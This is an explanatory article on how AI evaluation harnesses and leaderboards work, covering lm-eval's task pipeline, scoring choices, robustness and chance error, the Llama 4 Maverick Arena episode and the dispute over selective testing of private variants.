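# Evaluation harnesses and robustness testing: measuring AI models beyond leaderboard scores

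## What an evaluation harness is and what its score measures

An evaluation harness is software that gives an AI model test questions, collects its answers and computes a score from them. The questions come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items (single questions or tasks) plus a rule for what counts as a correct answer. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a typical benchmark, with 14,042 multiple-choice items on 57 subjects. Leaderboards are public rankings of models by benchmark score. As Silva, Gomes and Branco explain in *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), many leaderboards are open, meaning that anyone can request a test of a model, and the operators run it and publish the result.

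Evaluation harnesses matter largely because different groups run the same benchmark in different ways. A benchmark's creators publish questions and perhaps some code, which other groups rewrite for their own models. Each rewrite involves small decisions about wording, spacing and how to handle answers that don't follow the expected format. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open language models, wrote its Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval) to address this problem. According to EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs*, these details often determine how well a model performs, so results from one codebase do not carry over to another. Its remedy is to test every model on the same inputs with the same code.

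The harness covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, according to the project's front page (EleutherAI, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*), and it powered the now-archived Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), call it an "orchestration" library in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they do have opinions on how to run each one, so every task comes with a default setting. A setting is one complete set of harness choices, including the prompt template, the order of the options, the scoring rule and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). Users can override any of these choices.

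### One item from start to finish

The tutorial in EleutherAI's *Your First Task* has a question about the capital of France, with Berlin, Madrid, Paris and London as the options. Suppose it sits in a small benchmark of capitals. For lm-eval, that benchmark is a table of rows plus a task file, which could look like this:

```yaml
task: capitals
dataset_path: my_org/capitals
test_split: test
formats: mcqa
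doc_to_text: question
doc_to_choice: options
doc_to_target: key
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The top lines name the task and the source of its rows. The `doc_to_` lines name the columns that hold the question, the options and the key, which is the number of the right option, counting from zero (2 for Paris). EleutherAI wants authors to raise the version number after every breaking change so that nobody accidentally compares an old score with a new one.

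To load the item, the harness reads one row. It then fills the prompt template, the fixed text into which each item goes. `mcqa`, for multiple-choice question answering, selects a stock template that prints the question, lists the four cities on lines lettered A to D, and ends with "Answer:". If the user has asked for worked examples (few-shot examples), they go in front. The harness also puts a single space between the prompt and the answer, and the tutorial warns authors not to add another. The warning matters because Biderman and colleagues list whitespace among the things that can shift a model's score significantly.

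Next comes the call to the model. The user starts it with one command, whose arguments EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* lists:

```
lm-eval run --tasks capitals --include_path ./tasks \
  --model hf --model_args pretrained=gpt2 \
  --log_samples --output_path results
```

The `--model` option selects the model adapter, the code that translates the harness's requests for a particular kind of model. `hf` loads open weights through Hugging Face's software, `vllm` uses a faster engine, and other adapters reach commercial models over the internet. This choice can affect the result because vLLM's output occasionally differs from Hugging Face's. EleutherAI treats Hugging Face's output as the reference and supplies a script for checking vLLM against it.

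What the harness sends depends on the scoring method. Under likelihood scoring, it makes four requests, one per option, and each time the model returns the log-probability of that option as the continuation of the prompt, without generating any text. Suppose the log-probabilities are −2.1 for A, −3.0 for B, −0.4 for C and −2.6 for D. C has the highest, and the answer key is C, so the item scores 1. EleutherAI's code for accuracy does little more than take the position of the largest number and compare it with the key.

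Under generation scoring, the model writes a response and the harness has to find the answer in it. In lm-eval a "filter" does this, usually with a regular expression (a search pattern for text). One pattern in EleutherAI's *Filters* looks for a number after the words "The answer is". Under this filter, a model that works out the sum and finishes with "so that makes 42" gets no credit. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because many of its answers did not have the form the scorer required, the word "Answer:" and a letter. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes from experiments that answer extraction is part of the definition of a benchmark.

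A single batch of outputs can yield several scores. EleutherAI's documentation shows a task built on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which the model answers each problem 64 times. One filter keeps the first answer, a second takes the most common answer among the first eight, and a third takes the most common among all 64. The results table then has three rows for the same model, one for each filter.

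After extraction, the harness scores each response against the key, reduces repeated responses to one value per item, and aggregates over the items. According to EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, a task file can ask for 64 answers per item, but by default the harness scores only the first, which a hurried user could miss. The final score also depends on the averaging method. Suppose a benchmark has two subjects, and a model gets 90 of 100 astronomy items and 900 of 1,500 law items right. The average over items is 61.9%, but the average over subjects is 75%. MMLU's official script averages over items, and Biderman and colleagues put the difference between the two methods at several percentage points on that benchmark. Papers often don't state which method they used.

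Finally, the harness writes the result to disk with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score). With `--log_samples`, it also saves every prompt and output. This log is more useful than the score because other people can use it to read the failures and rescore the answers without running the model again. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of how to choose settings for models that have had no chat training, used roughly 18,000 GPU hours to run lm-eval and kept one result file for each combination of model checkpoint, task, prompt, question formulation and number of examples. Comparing all the settings from those files took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

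Other harnesses have a similar structure. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of harnesses in use, divides their work into stages that include running and scoring, and found that 96.5% of them compute benchmark-level statistics from per-item scores. Their purposes differ more. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is meant to be broad and measures efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, but its *Maintenance Mode Policy* has ruled out new features and new leaderboard results since June 1, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a toolkit for building evaluations, including those of agents, and the institute uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models. OpenAI published *simple-evals*, a small library, to show how it obtained the accuracy figures in its model announcements, and stopped adding new models to it in July 2025.

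### The Key Problem

All these programs have to decide whether an answer is right. "Paris", "It's Paris, of course" and "the city where the Louvre stands" all answer the question about France. A person sees this at once, but a program needs a way to tell that differently worded sentences mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for that are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem and trace much of the design of language-model evaluation to it.

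The most common solution is to restrict the form of the answer so that a program can check it. The test can use multiple choice, match the output against a known string, or require a fixed format. In a few fields, a program can check whether the answer works, for example by running code against tests. Restricting the answer makes the test measure something narrower than the skill of interest (picking Paris from a list is easier than naming it), and strict matching rejects good answers that are worded unexpectedly.

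Software can also estimate how close an answer is to a reference answer. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it doesn't recognize paraphrases. Evaluators now often use a language model as the judge, which can handle free text but reintroduces the Key Problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, warns that model judges do not always return the same verdict and that evaluators need to calibrate them against human graders.

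Evaluators check the other grading methods against expert human graders, but experts are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes, especially when judging whether a complicated factual answer is correct.

The Portuguese leaderboard of Silva and colleagues combines several of these scoring methods. On its translated version of GPQA Diamond, the model has to answer with a letter. On a set of questions about Portuguese culture ("What is the longest bridge?"), an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference string, regardless of capitalization. For 939 requests that a model should refuse, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts each reply into one of six categories, such as refusal, disclaimer or compliance.

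This circularity is a bigger problem in some of these cases than in others. A judge that has the reference answer has an easier job than the model under test. For example, one question on the Portuguese leaderboard asks for the chromosomal band of a particular gene, and a judge can compare a reply with "11q13" without knowing any genetics. The 939 harmful requests have no reference answer, so the score is only as accurate as the judge's reading of the reply. Biderman and colleagues say that the Key Problem has no correct solution, only a best one for a given purpose. If so, the choice of grader is part of the evaluation setting, and two scores from different graders are not quite scores on the same test.

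### What a score depends on

Nobody, then, ever measures a model by itself. A benchmark score is the value of a function with four inputs:

score = f(model, setting, items, run)

The items are the particular questions in the benchmark, and the run is one execution with its own random draws. A score reflects the model alone only if the other three inputs barely affect it. Experiments that vary one input at a time can measure these effects, which are sometimes small.

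*Inference for Reasoning Models* scored the same model weights on the same sample of MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, and the fourth gave 21.1%. In the fourth, the harness read the probability of each answer letter at the first position of the reply, but the prompt was wrapped in a chat template, the markup that presents a text to the model as a conversation. With that template, the answer letter did not reliably come first. The paper rightly treats 21.1% as the result of this mismatch and not as an estimate of what the model knows, but a leaderboard would have listed it in the same way as the other scores.

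When an outside evaluator gets a different score from the one a developer published, it may be unable to find the cause. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it cannot say which setting was responsible because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature.

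Changing an evaluation setting can shift some models' scores more than others, which can change their rankings. Biderman and colleagues tested older open models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two common prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness scores the text of each possible answer. In the "MMLU style", the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the harness scores the letters. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% in the cloze style to 72.4% in the MMLU style, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Mistral's lead is therefore 9.9 points in the cloze style and 46.5 in the MMLU style, and both figures are valid.

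The items matter because a benchmark is a sample. Most people who read an MMLU score care about how a model handles questions of that kind, not about the 14,042 in the benchmark. AI 800-3, a report from the US standards institute NIST, addresses this by using a statistical model to estimate "generalized accuracy" from benchmark results, along with the difficulty of each item and the sources of the variation. The run matters too. Biderman and colleagues reproduce two charts of the same models on GPQA, one from a single run and one from ten runs with confidence intervals. The first appears to show a clear order among the models, while the order in the second is much less clear.

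### Robustness, reliability and chance error

"Robust", "reliable" and "statistically significant" name different properties, and a model can have one without the others. People use the terms as if they were degrees of the same property.

Robustness is how little a model's performance changes when something that should not matter to the skill under test changes. For example, shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test on capitals might move Paris from C to A. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right before the shuffle and 70 after it is not robust to option order, and some of its original 90 correct answers depended on that order.

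Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds when it repeats the same task or a closely related one. Here nothing need change at all. An agent tries ten times to book the same flight for the same customer and manages it seven times. Its average of 70% may look respectable on a leaderboard, but the customer has no use for the average. (A later measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all of k attempts succeed.)

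Chance error is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would get with unlimited testing. Suppose a model would answer 80% of all questions about capitals correctly. On a random sample of 100 questions, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A score of 77% or 84% would therefore be unsurprising, and a 3-point lead by another model would be weak evidence that it is better. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 2 points.

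Chance error is a defect of the measurement, and more testing reduces it. More testing doesn't make an agent that fails three times in ten more reliable; it only measures that failure rate more precisely. A model can also be perfectly reliable without being robust. For example, a model with no randomness in its output can answer a question correctly in one wording and give the same wrong answer every time in another. The standard error that lm-eval prints by default only estimates how much the score would vary with a new sample of questions, not how much it would vary if the model answered the same questions again.

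Sources define reliability differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which borrows from safety engineering in other fields, uses it as an umbrella term for four properties: consistency over identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. Its "consistency" is closest to reliability in the narrower sense above. The narrower sense has the practical advantage of separating reliability, which one tests by repeating a run unchanged, from robustness, which one tests by changing something on purpose.

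### The harness and the scaffold

The word "harness" has a second meaning, which causes confusion when the model under test is an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. To work this way, a language model needs another program to give it instructions, carry out its tool calls, return the results, drop old material when the text grows too long, and control when the run ends. This program is the scaffold, though many people call it the agent harness, or just the harness.

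Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with a researcher who asked around at a large conference and got differing explanations. The glossary makes a finer distinction than most, using "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that runs it. It notes that in popular products, "harness" refers to everything except the model. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the two main senses of "harness". An evaluation harness runs and grades the tests, while an agent harness, or scaffold, enables the model to act.

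The flight booking example shows how the evaluation harness and the scaffold divide the work. The evaluation harness sets up a mock airline with a database, gives the agent the customer's request, and starts the agent. The scaffold then passes searches and form entries back and forth between the model and the airline until the agent stops, and the evaluation harness grades the attempt. In Anthropic's version of this example, the agent may say that it booked the flight, but the grader checks whether the database contains a reservation. Roughly, the scaffold is the part that would still be needed if nobody were scoring the agent, because customers need it too. One piece of software can contain both. In Inspect, for example, the component that produces the answer, called the "solver", can be a single call to the model or a complete scaffold.

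For agents, the scaffold is therefore another choice that can greatly affect the score. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations from its best-practice document on automated testing because scaffold design, agent reliability and the configuration of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which the agent works) raise methodological questions of their own. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, cites independent monitoring of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. By comparison, the paper notes, authors commonly report a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in the model. An agent's score describes the model and the scaffold together,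 so a published table that names only the model omits a factor that can affect the score more than the difference between one model and the next.

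## How a leaderboard rank can hide fragile performance

A leaderboard gives each model one score and ranks models by it. The top model can still fail badly on one kind of question, or lose its lead if someone rewords the prompt. A rank can hide these weaknesses because the score averages over items, reflects only one setting and often comes from a single run. The leaderboard may also include only the entries that a developer chose to show.

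Averaging can hide weak areas. Suppose a benchmark has four subjects of equal size. One model scores 80% in each. Another scores 95% in three subjects and 35% in law, so its average is also 80%. The two models get the same rank, but the second would be a much worse choice for a law firm.

Running every model in the same setting can be unfair because the setting may suit one model better than another, as happened with Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B on ARC Challenge. People who see results from only one setting can't notice this.

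Luck affects the rank too. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. The scores from two runs of this agent will differ by five points or more nearly half the time. On a crowded leaderboard, five points can move an agent several places.

Finally, a developer can test ten versions of a model and publish only the best result. The published number may be accurate for that test, but readers would interpret it differently if they knew about the other nine.

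### Which of two models is better?

Suppose a leaderboard gives model A 84% and model B 82%. Someone then reruns both on the same questions with a different but equally sensible prompt, and A scores 60% and B scores 81%.

| Model | Published setting | Second setting | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| B | 82% | 81% | 81.5% | 81% |

A has the higher published score, but B has the higher mean and the higher worst score. A company that writes all its own prompts and can copy the published setting exactly has reason to prefer A. A company whose customers type whatever they like should look at the mean. The worst score matters most if one bad configuration could do serious harm and nobody can rule it out in advance.

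The mean in the table gives the two settings equal weight, which is a choice. If a share *w* of real use resembles the published setting and the rest resembles the second, A comes out ahead only when

84*w* + 60(1 − *w*) > 82*w* + 81(1 − *w*)

which requires *w* to exceed about 91%. A tester who wanted A to win could add ten near-copies of the published setting to the average, and A would lead again, by 82.0% to 81.9%.

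The worst score can only fall as testers try more settings, and one faulty setting can determine it. The meaningless 21.1% on MMLU, for example, would have counted as that model's worst score. Before using the worst score, testers have to check that every setting is a valid way to ask the question.

### How the Arena ranks models

The best-documented case of developers choosing which entries to show comes from Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, before dropping the "LM" in January 2026. Visitors type a prompt, read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. There is no answer key, so the site measures what its visitors prefer.

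The Arena turns these votes (it calls each comparison a "battle") into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a score *s* such that the difference between two scores predicts who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400))

A 100-point lead means that model A should win about 64% of decisive votes, while a 10-point lead means about 51%. The method can compare two models that never meet through their shared opponents, but it assumes that the recorded battles are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

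### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, Meta's press release highlighted an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, the mid-size model. That score put Maverick in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one people could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes its answers as expressive and full of emojis, unlike the released model's. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed that the result applied to the public release. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that the entry was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more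 than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to the AI news site Skila AI.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

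A fall of 30 places is too large to be due to chance. Visitors preferred the experimental model, and more votes would have confirmed that. The error was in the label, which led people to read the experimental model's score as a different model's score.

### Private variants on the Arena

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing on the Arena went well beyond one model. They examined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 unnamed variants on the main Arena and Google had 10. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The start-up Reka had one active variant, and academic labs had none. Providers saw their scores privately and could discard the ones they didn't like.

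To measure this effect, the team submitted the same checkpoint of its own Aya-Vision-8B model to the Arena twice, without disclosing that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The team then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

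Providers that enter more variants also get more data, since they can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

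Most of the authors work for Cohere, which builds the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

The Arena team disputed much of the paper. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it makes these main points:

- Its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI.
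- The two identical checkpoints had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.
- The paper's simulated gain of 100 points depended on a spread between variants that its authors had picked arbitrarily. The Arena's own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.
- ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so a gain there does not establish a gain with human voters.

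The Arena's objection to the simulation is well founded. The paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text but about 100 points from only 10 in the summary of the same section. These figures cannot both be right, because the gain grows with the number of variants. The Arena's objection about ArenaHard is also fair, although Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena scores.

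The Arena's answer about the identical checkpoints does not address Singh and colleagues' argument, which holds even if the two copies are equal in quality. If chance can move a model past four competitors, a provider that may enter twice and keep the better score gains an advantage from chance alone.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test of it gives either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A single test is right on average. Now the developer enters two copies and publishes the higher score. The result is 1190 only if both copies come out low, which happens one time in four, so the average published score is

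¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205

With five copies, the average rises to about 1209. The model has not changed.

Real scores vary more smoothly, roughly along a bell curve. For *N* equally good variants with independent errors, the expected best score is

true score + *c*(*N*) × standard error

where *c*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. The table applies this to two amounts of noise. The confidence intervals on Cohere's identical checkpoints, about 21 points each way, imply a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Models with some 4,000 votes on the November 2026 leaderboard have intervals of 10 points each way, or a standard error of about 5.

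| Variants tested | *c*(*N*) | Inflation, standard error 5 | Inflation, standard error 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests therefore looks about right for a model with a few thousand votes. Whether that is "minimal", as the team says, depends on how close the competing models' scores are. On the leaderboard of November 22, 2026, 11 points separated fourth place from tenth.

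The inflation fades with new votes, as the Arena says, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. An 11-point bias from 3,000 early votes is still about 5.5 points after 3,000 new ones. Discarding the early votes would remove the bias at once.

Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is usually real. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The best-looking variant will score about 22 points above the family's average. About 18 of those points reflect a better model and about 4 are luck. The real gain is the strongest part of the Arena's reply, in which it argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

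But "better" here means better at winning votes on the Arena, as the experimental Maverick was. A competitor that entered only one variant could not pick the best of several, so the ranking partly reflects how many variants each company entered.

### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked the leaderboard's operators to make five changes: publish every score permanently, set a public limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time), remove old open and proprietary models at equal rates, sample models with uncertain scores more often, and list every removed model. They made the last request because they had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement, while the official list had 47.

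LMArena revised its policy in May 2025. It promised a public list of retired models and explicitly allowed every provider to test several variants. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after release.

Arena's rules were stricter in some respects by April 30, 2026, the date on its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Any model tested anonymously on the site before release now gets a "preliminary" mark until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the provider tried. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough. Another rule directly addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a provider that wants a leaderboard score for an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the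 model until it can test it again.

The paper's central complaint still applies. Under the later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers may test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The only stated limit is the system's capacity. In the 2025 policy, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the later version mentions only "a fraction of the data".

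Arena publishes changes to its method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. According to the changelog, in May 2026 Arena began correcting for two biases in a new stream of votes: visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after July 1, so it can evidently leave out early votes.

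Arena has also become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports annualized revenue of $100 million from evaluations that Arena sells to AI developers and other companies. Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore potential customers. This makes the missing private scores harder to overlook, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

### What rankings can establish

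Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts nearly all of the usual criticism of them but still defends rankings. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake was ignoring statisticians' textbook advice to keep test data locked away. Machine-learning researchers instead put theirs online and competed on the same items for years. This should have made the results worthless, but the field made real progress.

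Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets, although their accuracies changed. Researchers then built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

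This is good evidence that a benchmark can identify the better design, but weaker evidence that a leaderboard can identify the better language model, because the ImageNot experiment trained every design on the same data. Developers train language models on data that they choose themselves and rarely disclose. Hardt points out that a worse model may simply have "crammed better for the test". He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. That requires access that many commercial developers don't give, and it doesn't measure how a model performs as sold, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know.

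Hardt also warns that when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the leaderboard sorts by average rank. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A leads. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that task. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is 1.67, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this reversal, but it would treat a point on an easy task as equal to a point on a hard one.

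When the test setting changes, the leading model stays ahead if its lead is larger than the amount it loses relative to its rival. On ARC Challenge, Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 46.5 points and lost 36.6 of them when the prompt style changed, so it stayed ahead. The order held even though the scores changed greatly, much as Hardt would predict. In the invented example, Model A led Model B by only 2 points and lost 23 relative to it, so it fell behind. Leads as small as Model A's are common at the top of a leaderboard, where readers pay the most attention.

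Arena now shows some of this uncertainty by printing a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's confidence interval. Arena finds a model's worst place by counting the other models whose upper limits are above that model's lower limit, then adding one. This method is cautious because it assumes that every other model's error is unfavourable to the model at the same time. In mid-November 2026, the top two models on the text leaderboard, both from Google, scored 1526 and 1522, and each had a spread of 1 to 3. The spreads were much wider further down, where the model in 24th place could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th.

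A lead can be certain but still small. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first-place model should beat the 24th-place model in only about 56% of decisive votes.

A model's rank can also change when the model doesn't. In early September, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, two ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a gap that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) described as within the margin of error. On November 22, its score was three points lower, at 1504, but Arena (2026) listed it sixth because five newer models had entered above it.

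## Setting up a run: prompts, scoring and access to the model

Even with an answer key, whoever runs a benchmark still has to decide how to word the prompt, how to read the replies and where to get the model. The benchmark's paper often leaves these choices open. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, comparing each paper's description with what its code did. They then reran the models under one harness that made consistent choices where possible. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, although the questions and answer keys stayed the same. Many of the faults they found are obvious in the saved prompts and replies but much harder to guess from a score.

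### The prompt template and its examples

The safest template is usually one that other people already use, because it keeps the new score comparable with published ones. Biderman and colleagues use the procedure most model developers agree on, and turn to a benchmark's official code only if there is no agreement. They do this partly because developers rarely change their habits and outsiders often can't run the developers' models, so everyone else has to match the developers' procedure.

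Whether to put worked examples before the question depends on the model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may not answer a bare question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows a multiple-choice item for which the model's most likely next word was "Zygote" rather than one of the four answer letters. Examples make the expected pattern clear. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, prompts for base models included three to eight or more examples, typically five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K.

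OpenAI's simple-evals library gives the model a plain instruction and has it reason step by step, because this is closer to how people use chat models. OpenAI calls worked examples in the prompt a carryover from base models. This is a good argument for testing chat models without examples, since they follow instructions, but it doesn't apply to base models.

Examples can also cause trouble when the model writes out its answer, because a base model may continue the pattern after answering. On DROP, a reading test, Mistral 7B correctly answered "10" and then began a new passage about the New Orleans Hornets. A user pointed out in Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that the scorer had used the whole text instead of the "10". In a log, this fault appears as a correct answer followed by unrequested text.

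Some templates contain mistakes that affect only certain models. The template for CyberMetric, a cybersecurity test, described the answer format with a literal placeholder. Berriche and colleagues found that two of their ten models responded with mostly empty text, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. These four models scored as much as 90.9 points below the others, but all four gave valid answers once the placeholder was removed. If a log shows the same useless reply on item after item, the cause is more likely to be the template than a lack of knowledge.

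SecEval, another of the eight benchmarks, has a less visible fault. Its prompt says to select the correct "answers", but some questions are worded as if only one were correct. Eight models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the 927 questions with several correct options, and got no credit for those replies. To find this in a log, a tester has to count the one-letter replies to questions whose answer keys have two or more letters.

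### Temperature and limits on the reply

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeated runs give nearly the same output and one run seems enough. At higher temperatures the answers vary, and the tester has to do several runs.

But some models need a higher temperature to work as intended. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores that users had reported. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of them to wrong sampling parameters. In thinking mode, the company's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, meaning that the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If a developer recommends values like these, they are the better default, because customers will probably use them too. Using a single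 temperature for every model tests some of them in a way that their developers advise against, even though it looks fairer.

The log should record the settings the harness sent to the model, since these may differ from the ones in the paper. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its script in effect always picks the most likely token. Primus-Merged's scores under the two settings differed by 40 points, and 274 of its 500 answers changed between right and wrong. Berriche and colleagues attribute this mostly to how well the model followed the answer format, not to its knowledge.

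Limits on reply length can distort scores even more. RedSage-Bench cuts off each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while still reasoning, so the harness collected empty replies. Letting the model finish, and removing its reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allows five tokens per reply, but Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The scorer still found a few matching letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%. Anyone who opened the logs would have seen blank replies in the Qwen run and identical error messages in the GPT run.

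### Likelihood scoring

Under likelihood scoring, the harness adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option. For an option *a* with *m* tokens, after the prompt *x*, the sum is

log P(*a* | *x*) = log p(*a*₁ | *x*) + log p(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + … + log p(*a*ₘ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ₋₁)

The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so each further token can only lower the sum, and long options start at a disadvantage. Length normalization tries to correct this by dividing by the number of tokens *m* or the number of bytes *b* (for plain English text, the number of characters):

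score per token = log P(*a* | *x*) / *m*

score per byte = log P(*a* | *x*) / *b*

Suppose an item asks for the capital of Australia. "Sydney" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0. "Canberra" is two tokens whose log-probabilities total −2.6.

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1 | 6 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.333 |
| Canberra | 2 | 8 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −0.325 |

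The same model output counts as Sydney, the wrong answer, under the summed rule and as Canberra, the right answer, under the per-token rule.

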